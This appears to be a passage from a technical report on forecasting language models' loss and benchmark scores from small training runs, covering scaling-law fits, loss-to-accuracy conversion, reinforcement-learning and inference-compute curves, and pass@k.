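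The choice greatly affects an extrapolation. The exponent that Pearce and Song quote from the 2020 study, 0.057, implies that ten times the compute lowers the loss by 12%. That would reduce Chinchilla's predicted loss from 1.97 to 1.73, which is below the corrected estimate of the irreducible loss. Kaplan and colleagues' law for compute predicted a lower loss than their law for data allowed at a scale far beyond their experiments, and they expected their predictions to break down before that point.

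### GPT-4's predicted loss

OpenAI used the method on a frontier model of its time. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting

L(C) = a × C^b + c

to models trained with the same methodology and at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Here c is the irreducible loss, and b is negative. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the main run began, without using any of its partial results. The target was GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data, and OpenAI reported that the curve predicted it with high accuracy.

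OpenAI's successful prediction of GPT-4's loss is strong evidence that a developer with tight control of the training recipe can predict a much larger model's loss from small training runs. OpenAI had designed its training methods to behave predictably at different scales, partly because tuning a model of GPT-4's size by trial and error was impractical. But this is a single success, and OpenAI could choose which results to publish. The result also concerns only loss, and predicting task scores requires a further step.

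### How small the runs can be

Researchers have often found scaling laws unreliable when fitted to models with fewer than about 100 million parameters. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, blame poor tuning. They trained models of seven sizes, from 4 million to 268 million parameters, on educational web text, using up to 32 tokens per parameter. For each run they drew random values for seven hyperparameters, including the learning rate, the batch size and the length of the warm-up. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to the models with 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters, used those with 67 and 134 million to check their decisions, and kept those with 268 million for the final test.

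The result depended heavily on how many configurations were tried at each size. With 4, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the points were still too noisy for a reliable fit. With 64, a clear law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and with 256, the law was accurate. Each fitted law was judged by how well it predicted the best losses from the whole search.

With all the data, which included more than 800 configurations at each fitted size, the predicted loss at 268 million parameters was typically off by about 0.0045 bits per character (loss measured per character instead of per token). The test model had eight times as many parameters as the largest fitted model and took about 64 times as much compute to train, because the number of training tokens also grew with model size.

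Small models need a longer search because good configurations are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best attainable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would therefore have a 28% chance of finding at least one such configuration for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger. If a developer gives every size the same small number of tries, the small models will tend to fall further short of their best loss, and the fitted curve will be too steep.

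Lourie and colleagues also estimated how many hyperparameters effectively matter at each model size, and found that the number fell towards one as models grew. If we ignore random variation between runs, the gap to the best loss shrinks as M^(−2/g), where M is the number of configurations tried and g is the number of hyperparameters that matter. Going from 4 configurations to 256 would cut the gap by a factor of 16 if g were 3, and by a factor of about 4,000 if g were 1.

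Searching over 256 configurations at each of the four fitted sizes would take about a third of the compute of one run with a billion parameters. A run of that size uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million parameters or 65,536 runs with 4 million.

Other choices improved the law but were not essential. Tuning separately for each combination of size and token budget halved the squared error on the test model, and lowering the learning rate at the end of training cut it by 98%. Lourie and colleagues also counted parameters in six ways, with and without the embeddings, and all six gave reasonable laws. This does not contradict Pearce and Song, who were estimating the best model size rather than the loss. Near the best model size, the loss changes slowly with size, so an error in the recommended split between model size and tokens can have little effect on the predicted loss.

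Porian and colleagues found similar evidence that tuning matters. A curve with an irreducible loss term extrapolated well for their tuned runs and badly for the others. They then trained a 901-million-parameter model with about three times the largest compute budget in the fit, and its loss of 2.943 fell on the predicted trend.

### Why long extrapolations depend on the irreducible loss

Even a well-tuned law becomes unreliable far from its data. Lourie and colleagues show why for a simple case in which the irreducible loss is already known. The logarithm of the reducible loss then falls in a straight line against the logarithm of model size. Suppose a developer fits the line to K equally spaced sizes, numbered from 1 to K, and that the measurement at size j is off by a small amount ε. The prediction for a model at position t on the same scale is then off by

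ε × [1/K + 12(j − m)(t − m) / (K(K² − 1))], where m = (K + 1)/2

If four model sizes double from 4 million to 34 million parameters and are numbered 1 to 4, a 268-million-parameter model is at position 7. A 1% error in the reducible loss at 34 million parameters shifts the prediction for that model by 1.6%, and the same error at 4 million shifts it by 1.1% in the opposite direction. For a model with 34 billion parameters, at position 14, the shifts are 3.7% and 3.2%. Errors at the two ends of the fitted range shift the prediction most, so a developer should tune the smallest and largest models most carefully.

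This formula depends on the length of the extrapolation relative to the range of the data, which may help to explain OpenAI's success. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, the points on GPT-4's curve span about ten orders of magnitude in compute, so the fitted runs covered about six and the extrapolation about four. Lourie and colleagues' four sizes cover less than two orders of magnitude.

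In practice the developer also has to estimate the irreducible loss, E, and the losses of small models provide little information about it. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with 34 million parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter would have a loss of about 4.2, of which 2.4 is reducible. With so much reducible loss, a low E with a slow decline fits the data about as well as a higher E with a faster decline. The reducible part is only 0.16 at Chinchilla's scale and would be less than 0.05 with a thousand times Chinchilla's compute. Nearly all of the predicted loss is then the estimate of E, which has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.06 even though the fit included models with billions of parameters.

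The original and corrected constants in the worked example show the same pattern, although a software fault caused most of the difference between them. Their predicted losses differ by 0.04 for Chinchilla and by 0.09 at a thousand times Chinchilla's compute. With unlimited compute they would differ by 0.13, which is the gap between the two values of E.

Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to separate samples of 128 runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The curves agreed closely near the data, but their estimates of the irreducible loss, E, varied wildly. A developer who compares two designs by extending their curves far enough is therefore comparing two poor estimates of E. When Lourie and colleagues compared two transformer designs, the predicted winner at large scale depended on whether they fitted a separate E for each design.

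Tests on other data also show that errors grow with the distance of extrapolation. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) refitted the Chinchilla formula to Hoffmann and colleagues' runs. The formula described the runs well when it was fitted to all of them. Its predictions were worse when it was fitted only to the cheaper runs, with a fiftyfold gap in compute between those and the most expensive held-out runs, and they worsened further as the gap widened. *Skaling* (2026) reports that on another collection of training runs, the formula's error far outside the fitted range was about three times its error inside. When the fit used only an L-shaped part of the grid of model sizes and token budgets, the error inside the range more than tripled, and the error far outside was almost four times that.

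A better formula can reduce these errors. When extrapolating far from the L-shaped data, the alternative tested in *Skaling* had about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's error, but it was hardly better when fitted to the full grid. Li and Maddison replaced the Chinchilla formula with a simplified mathematical model of the training process. Their model takes the batch size and the number of updates as separate inputs, and adds a term for the random noise from learning on small batches. It predicted losses more accurately than the Chinchilla formula at up to 1,000 times the compute of the fitted runs. Their largest runs used about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute, so the comparison doesn't show how well their model would work for a frontier run.

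## Turning predicted loss into predicted task scores

Predicting a model's loss, even perfectly, is not enough to predict how many exam questions the model will answer correctly. Some developers predict the loss and then convert it into a score using a curve fitted to smaller models. Others fit scores directly to training compute. Both methods have predicted scores on some benchmarks to within a point or two but have been far off on others.

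### From compute to loss to accuracy

The two-step method usually starts from a task loss instead of the loss on general text. The developer gives each small model the benchmark's questions and measures its average loss on the correct answers. This loss follows much the same kind of law as pretraining loss, so the developer fits the Chinchilla formula to it and predicts the larger model's task loss. An S-shaped curve then converts that loss into accuracy:

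accuracy = g + (c − g) × σ(k × (L₀ − L)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here g is the floor set by guessing, c is the ceiling, L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between them, and k sets how steeply accuracy rises as loss falls. The data for this curve also come from the small models, and from their checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training.

Meta used this method for its Llama 3 models in 2024. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta predicted accuracy on a single benchmark, ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. Meta also had to find the best model size for each compute budget first, which takes many extra training runs.

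Bhagia and colleagues wanted a method that needed less compute and worked for several benchmarks. They trained a "ladder" of 16 models, with four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and between 20 and 200 training tokens per parameter. They used it to predict the scores of two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. Training the whole ladder took 5.2 × 10²¹ operations, less than 1% of the compute for the two target models. The targets took roughly 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest ladder run.

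For MMLU, the fitted formulas were

L = 0.45 + 38.07 / N^0.23 + 100.09 / D^0.24

accuracy = 0.26 + 0.74 × σ(4.83 × (0.62 − L))

For the smaller target's exact figures of 6.9 billion parameters and 3.95 trillion tokens, the rounded constants give a loss of 0.45 + 0.21 + 0.09 ≈ 0.75 and an accuracy of about 52%. The model actually scored about 49%, and the unrounded constants predicted that to within 0.6 points, so rounding alone can shift the prediction by two or three points.

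The results for all eight benchmarks, which are multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense, were uneven:

| Benchmark | Error in task loss, 7B model | Error in accuracy, 7B model | Error in accuracy, 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.6 points | 0.3 points |
| PIQA | 2.0% | 0.8 points | 0.9 points |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.2 points | 2.1 points |
| Social IQa | 4.3% | 1.2 points | 1.7 points |
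| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 3.1 points | 3.5 points |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 5.2 points | 3.7 points |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 8.0 points | 10.0 points |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 10.4 points | 11.1 points |

On the two ARC benchmarks, the fitted law predicted too high a loss and therefore too low a score. On OpenBookQA, the loss prediction was good, but the conversion to accuracy failed. That benchmark has only 500 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of 2.2 points, which could explain part of the miss.

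Using the loss on general web text instead of the task loss cut the prediction errors for the 7B model to about 1 point on the ARC benchmarks, but raised them from 1.2 to 3.7 points on HellaSwag and Social IQa. Across all eight benchmarks, the average errors for the two models were about 2 and 3 points with the web-text loss, and about 4 points for each model with the task loss. Bhagia and colleagues still preferred the task loss because it did better on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have by far the most questions. A developer making a real forecast has to choose which loss to use before seeing the large model's scores.

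Bhagia and colleagues suggest checking how much a benchmark's loss fluctuates over the last ten checkpoints of the largest ladder model. Across ten benchmarks, this fluctuation correlated at 0.82 with the error in converting the 7B model's loss into accuracy. But the correlation depends mostly on one benchmark, Winogrande, which had the noisiest loss and the largest error. Among the other nine, it is only about 0.33, too weak to be much use as a warning.

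### How a small error in loss becomes a large error in accuracy

The conversion can magnify errors. Suppose a test has four options per question and accuracy follows

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 × σ(10 × (L₀ − L))

A model whose loss is L₀ scores 62.5%. If the developer's forecast of the loss is too low by 0.02, the predicted score is 66.2%, an error of nearly 4 points. For a weak model with a loss of L₀ + 0.3, the same mistake raises the predicted score only from 28.6% to 29.3%.

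The curve relating loss to accuracy is steeper for some benchmarks than for others. At the steepest point of Bhagia and colleagues' fitted curves, an error of 0.02 in loss changes predicted accuracy by about 1 point on CommonsenseQA and 4.6 points on HellaSwag. HellaSwag accuracy was still among the best predicted because its loss was so regular. On CommonsenseQA, the loss forecast was off by 11.7%, but the accuracy forecast was off by only 3.1 points.

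A smaller ladder makes the forecast worse. The relative error on MMLU was 1.3% when the ladder runs used 3.2% of the 7B model's compute, but around 12% when they used 0.1%. Adding larger models to the ladder helped more than training the small ones for longer.

The ladder also requires small models that score above chance. Bhagia and colleagues met this requirement by treating the option with the lowest loss as the model's answer. When models have to name a lettered option instead, small ones score at chance, so there is no curve to fit. For that format, the team had to use checkpoints from the target models' own training, up to about half of the 7B run and a quarter of the 13B run. The resulting MMLU forecasts were within 0.4 points of the actual scores, but a developer could not have used them to decide whether to start the run.

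### Predicting the score directly from compute

OpenAI predicted a coding score for GPT-4 without going through loss. The benchmark was HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and the quantity of interest was the pass rate p, the proportion of a model's attempts at a problem that pass the tests. As Krajewski and colleagues recount, OpenAI fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate,

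−mean(ln p) = a × C^(−k)

and extrapolated it across a factor of 1,000 in compute. The logarithm is undefined for a problem that a model never solves, so the method works only for problems that even the small models sometimes get right. OpenAI made its prediction for a subset of the benchmark. It also noted that performance on an individual problem could get worse as models grew, even though the average improved smoothly.

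The method did less well in a wider test. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used it to predict the pass rates of a 70-billion-parameter ByteDance model on eight benchmarks. The average error was 5.0 points and the largest was 8.8.

Krajewski and colleagues proposed a similar law for the accuracy of a whole benchmark:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1: Q = (accuracy − g) / (1 − g), where g is the accuracy expected from guessing. If a model's Q is 0.5 and α is 0.2, ten times the compute multiplies −ln Q by 10^(−0.2) ≈ 0.63, and Q rises to 0.65. On a test with four options, accuracy would rise from 62.5% to about 73%. The law produces an S-shaped curve from only two fitted constants, but it assumes that every model has the same ratio of tokens to parameters. For other ratios, Krajewski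 and colleagues replaced the right-hand side with A/N^α + B/D^β, which predicted held-out runs with an average error of 1.8 points.

They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens, and fitted the law to runs of at most 6 × 10²¹ operations. Among the larger runs, the average error ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ, a science test, to 5.6 on the mathematics problems of GSM8K. They also compared the direct and two-step methods on the same runs:

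| Method | Average error | Average relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, power law | 1.5 points | 2.0% |
| Direct, power law with a bend | 2.0 points | 2.7% |
| Two-step, straight line from loss to accuracy | 4.4 points | 6.7% |
| Two-step, S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy | 4.7 points | 6.4% |

Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to errors compounding, since any error in the predicted loss carries through the conversion curve. The advantage may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the direct law's relative error averages 4.7% across their individual benchmark results.

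Bhagia and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion. When they merged their two formulas into one and predicted accuracy directly, the errors grew on four of the eight benchmarks. But they had to estimate the merged formula's seven constants from 16 finished runs, and they could not use the checkpoints they had included when fitting the conversion curve. Krajewski and colleagues estimated two constants from dozens of runs and extrapolated over a much shorter range than Bhagia and colleagues did.

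Xu and colleagues' experiment falls between the two, since their target model took about 27 times as much compute as the largest of their small models. The direct method had an average error of 3.1 points, compared with 5.3 for a two-step method based on training loss. A simple direct law therefore looks like the better default when there are enough small runs to fit it.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

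A model's loss on the correct answer can fall steadily while its score changes erratically. Schaeffer and colleagues traced this to how evaluators compute multiple-choice scores. The model first assigns each option a probability, with everything else it might write next also getting a share. The evaluator then keeps only the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. The option with the highest probability counts as the model's answer, which scores 1 if correct and 0 if not.

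An invented example shows how a better model can lose the point:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Probability of the most tempting wrong answer | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Probability of the other two wrong answers together | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Loss on the correct answer | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Correct answer's share of the four options | 50% | 37.5% |
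| Score | 1 | 0 |

The larger model is three times as likely to write the correct answer, as we would expect from a scaling law for loss. But it is also much more likely to write one particular wrong answer, and a law fitted only to the probability of the correct answer can't predict that increase.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured the effect in five families of models on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how strongly the models' scores correlated with compute. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log probability of the correct answer. After the probabilities were rescaled to sum to 1 across the listed options, only about 40% did. Converting the rescaled probabilities into right and wrong answers weakened the relationship further. Replacing accuracy with the Brier score, which measures how far the rescaled probabilities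 are from the right answer without rounding them to 1 or 0, did not restore the lost correlation, because most of the decline came from the comparison with wrong answers.

These correlations are for single questions. Averaging over thousands of questions cancels much of the noise, so a benchmark's total score can follow a smooth curve even when scores on many of its questions do not.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest predicting the probabilities of the wrong answers as well. Bhagia and colleagues tried a version of this, replacing the task loss with one that also depends on the wrong options. When they knew the large model's true loss, the new loss estimated accuracy better, with an average error of 2.8% instead of 3.6%. But it was harder to extrapolate, and the error on MMLU rose from less than 1 point to 9 points for the 7B model and 10 for the 13B model. On PIQA, which has two options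 per question, the new loss was 0.69 for a model that guessed and 0.65 for one that scored 83%, so even a tiny error in the predicted loss could change the predicted accuracy a lot.

### How many tasks scale predictably

Benchmarks that researchers choose for a forecasting study may be easier to predict than most. Bhagia and colleagues, for example, left BoolQ and Winogrande out of their main results because the scores were too noisy. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 of them (39%) improved in the expected way, with scores close to a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss.

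The other 28 failed in several ways. As loss fell, some scores got worse, and some rose and then fell. Others were very noisy, showed no trend, or stayed flat before a sudden improvement that the earlier points gave no basis for predicting.

The pattern also depended on details of the experiment. Lourie, Hu and Cho could compare 10 of the tasks with results from a second study, and three looked clearly different. On CommonsenseQA, scores followed a clean trend in one study but rose and fell in the other, which used fewer answer options. On BoolQ, one study found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses, but a trend appeared over a wider range.

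The BoolQ result suggests that the 39% figure partly reflects how well researchers currently run these experiments. In their 2026 work on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues agree that carefully chosen metrics make some irregular tasks predictable, but they cite evidence that others remain irregular. They also argue that laws for task scores have the same tuning problems as laws for loss. Better tuning might therefore make some of the failed tasks predictable, but their experiments show its benefits only for loss. Until someone tests this on task scores, a developer should check each benchmark separately, without assuming that a benchmark predicted successfully in another laboratory will be predictable in their own.

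### When equal loss means equal ability

The two-step method assumes that models with the same loss will perform alike. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested when this is true, using more than 6,000 checkpoints. They related each model's loss on ordinary text, L₁, to its loss on the correct answers of several benchmarks, L₂:

L₂ = K × (L₁ − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are the irreducible losses on the two kinds of text, and K and κ are fitted. The researchers changed one part of the training recipe at a time to see whether the models moved to a different curve. Changing the model's size, the length of text it processed or the learning rate made almost no difference. Changing the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model takes as input, made little difference. Even replacing the Llama design with Mamba, which processes text very differently, had only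 a slight effect.

Changing the pretraining data moved the whole curve. The results for models with about 420 million parameters show how far:

| Design | Pretraining data | Average loss on ordinary text | Average loss on benchmark answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | C4 (general web pages) | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| Mamba | C4 (general web pages) | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 3.58 | 4.04 |
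| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 3.63 | 3.88 |

The two Llama models have the same average loss on ordinary text, but the one trained on educational pages has a much lower loss on benchmark answers. Two models can have the same average loss over many kinds of text while being better at different kinds, and the training data largely determines which kinds each model is better at.

Even the choice of text for measuring loss can change which training data looks better. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, Lourie, Hu and Cho found that models trained on the RedPajama dataset looked better than those trained on C4 when they measured loss on C4's web pages, but worse when they measured it on computer code. A forecaster who compares training data by loss alone could therefore pick either dataset.

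When the training data is held fixed, the evidence mostly supports using loss as a stand-in for ability. Lourie and colleagues compared two transformer designs trained on the same data and found that accuracy on several easy benchmarks followed the same trend against loss for both. However, Mayilvahanan and colleagues studied only loss on the correct answers, and their formula fitted ARC-Challenge even when the model never scored above chance. Two models with the same loss can also score differently because of the problem with wrong answers that Schaeffer and colleagues described.

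Xu and colleagues found that, at equal training loss, their smaller models often scored higher than larger ones on C-Eval, an exam benchmark, and changing the learning-rate schedule altered scores on GSM8K. They suggest that small models may learn more general skills because they need more training to reach a given loss. If they are right, a curve fitted to small models would overestimate a large model's score at the same loss.

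### Grouping questions by difficulty

A benchmark usually mixes easy and hard questions, which causes errors when a single curve converts average loss into an average score. If a model answers correctly with probability e^(−L), two questions with losses of 0.1 and 3.0 have success rates of 90% and 5%, an average of 48%. Applying the formula to the average loss of 1.55 gives only 21%. The gap is small when questions are about equally difficult, so Xu and colleagues grouped questions by difficulty before fitting.

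They gave each question to a series of small models, up to 100 times per model, and recorded how often each one succeeded. Questions with similar records went into the same group. For each group they fitted

accuracy = g + (1 − g) × e^(−aC^(−b) − c)

which is Krajewski and colleagues' law with an extra constant, c, that allows for a ceiling below 100%. They dropped groups that showed no useful trend, predicted accuracy on the rest, and used another curve to convert that figure into a score for the full benchmark.

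For the 70-billion-parameter model, trained on 8 trillion tokens, the average prediction error over eight benchmarks was 1.6 points and the largest was 2.4. The largest error was 6.0 points with the ordinary direct method and 9.4 with the two-step method.

Much of this accuracy came from using an existing large model as a reference. Xu and colleagues set the final conversion curve using that model's scores on both the predictable questions and the full benchmark. Without it, the average error was 4.0 points, worse than that of the ordinary direct method. An outside model, Qwen2-72B, worked as well as one of ByteDance's own, so a developer catching up with the frontier could use this approach, but one building the most capable model yet would have no comparable reference.

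### Using expert solutions

A weak model may fail a problem and still assign high probability to many steps of a correct solution. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, use this to get information from models that cannot yet solve the task. They run a model over solutions written by experts or by stronger models, and record at each token how uncertain the model's prediction was and how highly it ranked the token that the solution used. Combining ten such measurements with eight ways of weighting the tokens gives 80 proxy metrics.

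They tested these on three problems:

- To rank 18 reasoning models on difficult benchmarks, they trained a ranking formula on four benchmarks and applied it to two others. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.81 with the true ones, compared with 0.36 for loss on web text. The best single metric reached only 0.54.
- To choose between 25 sets of pretraining data, they trained very small models on each and predicted which sets would produce better models with a billion parameters. The best metric ordered more than 85% of pairs correctly using about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's compute. Ordinary benchmark scores needed roughly 10,000 times as much compute to do as well.
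- To forecast accuracy late in a training run, they used checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps of OLMo-3-7B to predict its scores at 1.4 million steps. The average error over ten benchmarks was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 when they used loss and 5.5 when they used compute.

The third result is the closest to forecasting a larger model, but it is less reliable than the average suggests. The proxy gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks. Its error was 0.1 points on MMLU but 6.9 points on OpenBookQA, where the forecast from compute was almost exact. All the checkpoints also came from one model, so the experiment does not show that the method can extrapolate from small models to large ones.

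### Which method to use

A developer with many runs at one ratio of tokens to parameters should start with the direct law if the small models clearly beat chance on the benchmark. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, because noise in those scores distorted the fit. The two-step method is more useful when the developer has few finished runs but many checkpoints. In that case, the developer should compare forecasts based on task loss with forecasts based on general text loss, and distrust both if they disagree by much.

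Grouping questions by difficulty is worth the repeated testing it requires when a larger reference model exists and the benchmark has enough questions to divide into groups. Xu and colleagues do not recommend it for multiple-choice tests, where a lucky guess looks like success. Their theory also does not cover models that reason before answering.

Many decisions don't require a predicted score. A developer choosing between two model designs trained on the same data can usually compare their losses, but expert solutions are a better guide than loss for choosing between datasets. Expert solutions are also the most promising source of information about tasks on which small models are still guessing, although Patel and colleagues have not yet used them to forecast accuracy on hard reasoning benchmarks.

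## Predicting gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Forecasters cannot tell from a predicted pretraining loss how much reinforcement learning will add to a model's task scores, as the comparison of GPT-4o and o3 showed. The gain depends on the amount of reinforcement-learning compute, the training tasks, the algorithm and how long the model may reason before it answers. None of these appears in the Chinchilla formula. Forecasters therefore need two more curves, one relating scores to reinforcement-learning compute and one relating them to inference compute.

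Pretraining loss still helps predict performance after reinforcement learning if the later training stays the same. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained small language models on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles, rewarding a model only if it got every move right. After the same amount of reinforcement learning, models with a lower pretraining loss nearly always solved more puzzles, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.99. Models that had seen more games in pretraining also improved faster. The same pattern appeared in a billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text. A developer who keeps the same training recipe can therefore forecast performance from pretraining loss, but needs to refit the relationship whenever the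 recipe changes.

### Fitting a curve to a reinforcement-learning run

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised chip) to find out how predictable these runs are. They trained models on mathematics problems and fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

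C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the pass rate that the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Together, C_mid and B describe the run's efficiency.

Suppose a model starts at 30%, has a ceiling of 65% and is halfway between them after 10,000 GPU-hours. If B is 1, the curve gives 59% at 50,000 GPU-hours and 62% at 100,000. If B is 2, it gives 64% at 50,000.

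The largest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the S-shaped curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and its extrapolation closely matched the rest. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, they fitted the first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted the score up to 45,000. A power law of the kind used for pretraining did much worse. When fitted to the 8-billion-parameter run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, it gave a ceiling of 100%, but this fell to 74% when the data before 5,000 GPU-hours were left out. The S-shaped curve gave 64.5% in both cases, and the run levelled off near 65%.

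These extrapolations covered factors of only 2 and 2.8 in compute, compared with at least 10,000 for the prediction of GPT-4's loss. Each curve also came from the early part of the run it predicted. Such a curve can help a developer decide whether to continue that run, but it gives no forecast for a different base model.

The ceiling depends on the whole training recipe as well as the model. More precise arithmetic in the final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in an early version of the recipe, but made little difference to the same model once the other improvements were in place. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised its ceiling, so an early comparison would have favored the shorter limit.

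Khatri and colleagues measured pass rates on 1,000 problems held out from the training collection, which is an easier target than a new benchmark. When they trained on small batches of problems, scores on the held-out problems kept rising after scores on outside benchmarks had stalled.

### How the curves have held up

The middle of an S-shaped curve, well before it levels off, looks like a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Shen and colleagues therefore used a straight line, since most of their runs were too short to show where the ceiling was. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two shapes in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* by fitting both to the first 200 steps of two runs and then continuing training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

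Both shapes explained over 99% of the variation in the early data on average, but they diverged afterwards. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. The one trained on mathematics and code levelled off, and the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. It was therefore impossible to tell from a good early fit which shape would hold. Predictions for mathematics benchmarks were reliable in both runs, while those for coding and planning were more erratic.

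Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found a similar limit when they extrapolated across model sizes. They fitted

ln(1 − R) = −k(N) × ln C + E(N), with k(N) = K / (1 + N₀ / N)

where R is again the pass rate, N is the number of parameters, and K and N₀ are fitted constants. Larger models learned faster, but k levelled off beyond 32 billion parameters. A fit to models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters accurately predicted how fast a 72-billion-parameter model would learn mathematics. The training barely improved scores in coding and science, however, and made the larger models worse at logic puzzles.

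Large developers report steady gains over much longer runs. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows that scores on the training tasks rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps, and that scores on unseen tasks rose smoothly. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes the same pattern over thousands of steps. But Microsoft's run sometimes collapsed, and the team restarted it by training a base model on successful reasoning from earlier in the run. They also switched to newer base models during the run and raised the output limit from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. The trend includes the effects of these repairs and improvements, so extrapolating it assumes that engineers will keep finding more.

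How well performance extrapolates also depends on the score used to measure it. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play two video games and found that average reward did not extrapolate well. They then ranked the agents by Elo, the rating system used in chess, counting a win whenever one agent outscored another on the same level. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 241 points in one game and 224 in the other, and the trend continued up to 100 times the compute of the small runs. On the usual Elo scale, an agent with a 241-point lead wins about 80% of the time. Zheng and colleagues still doubt that such laws exist for every environment, because in one game the best model size did not grow steadily with compute.

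### Longer reasoning

A trained model can also score higher by using more compute on each answer. The score of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, on the AIME mathematics competition rose from about 20% to 80% when its inference compute increased a hundredfold.

Recent agents can use far larger budgets. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. About 8% of its short cybersecurity tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on simulated computer networks, its performance was still improving at 100 million tokens.

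Extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within the standard budget. The article also describes a power law relating the tokens an agent uses to the time a human expert needs for the same task, based on 289 software and cybersecurity tasks. A forecaster could use this relationship to estimate the token budget longer tasks will need.

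The curve for one model may not apply to its successor, because reinforcement learning changes how efficiently a model reasons. During training, Meta penalised Muse Spark for long reasoning. On AIME and some other tests, the model first improved by reasoning for longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its reasoning again and improved further.

### Repeated attempts

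Inference compute can also pay for many separate attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, called pass@k, is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that every attempt fails. For p = 0.05:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

Applying this formula to a benchmark's average score makes the forecast much too high. All the attempts come from the same model, with the same gaps in its knowledge, so if one attempt fails, the next is more likely to fail too. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem in a tenth of the benchmark and no chance on the rest. Its average score is 5%, but it can't solve more than 10% of the problems, however many attempts it gets.

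Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave a model up to 250 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs. The share it solved rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. If every problem had had a 15.9% chance of success, 250 independent attempts would have solved nearly all of them.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the slower rise. On any one problem the chance of total failure falls exponentially with k, but some problems have such a small p that they remain unsolved for a very long time. With enough of these, the benchmark average follows

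−ln(average pass@k) ≈ a × k^(−b)

A curve through Brown and colleagues' two data points has b ≈ 0.21 and predicts that about 70% of problems would be solved with 2,500 attempts. Such a forecast depends on the success rates for the hardest problems, and those rates are the most difficult to measure.

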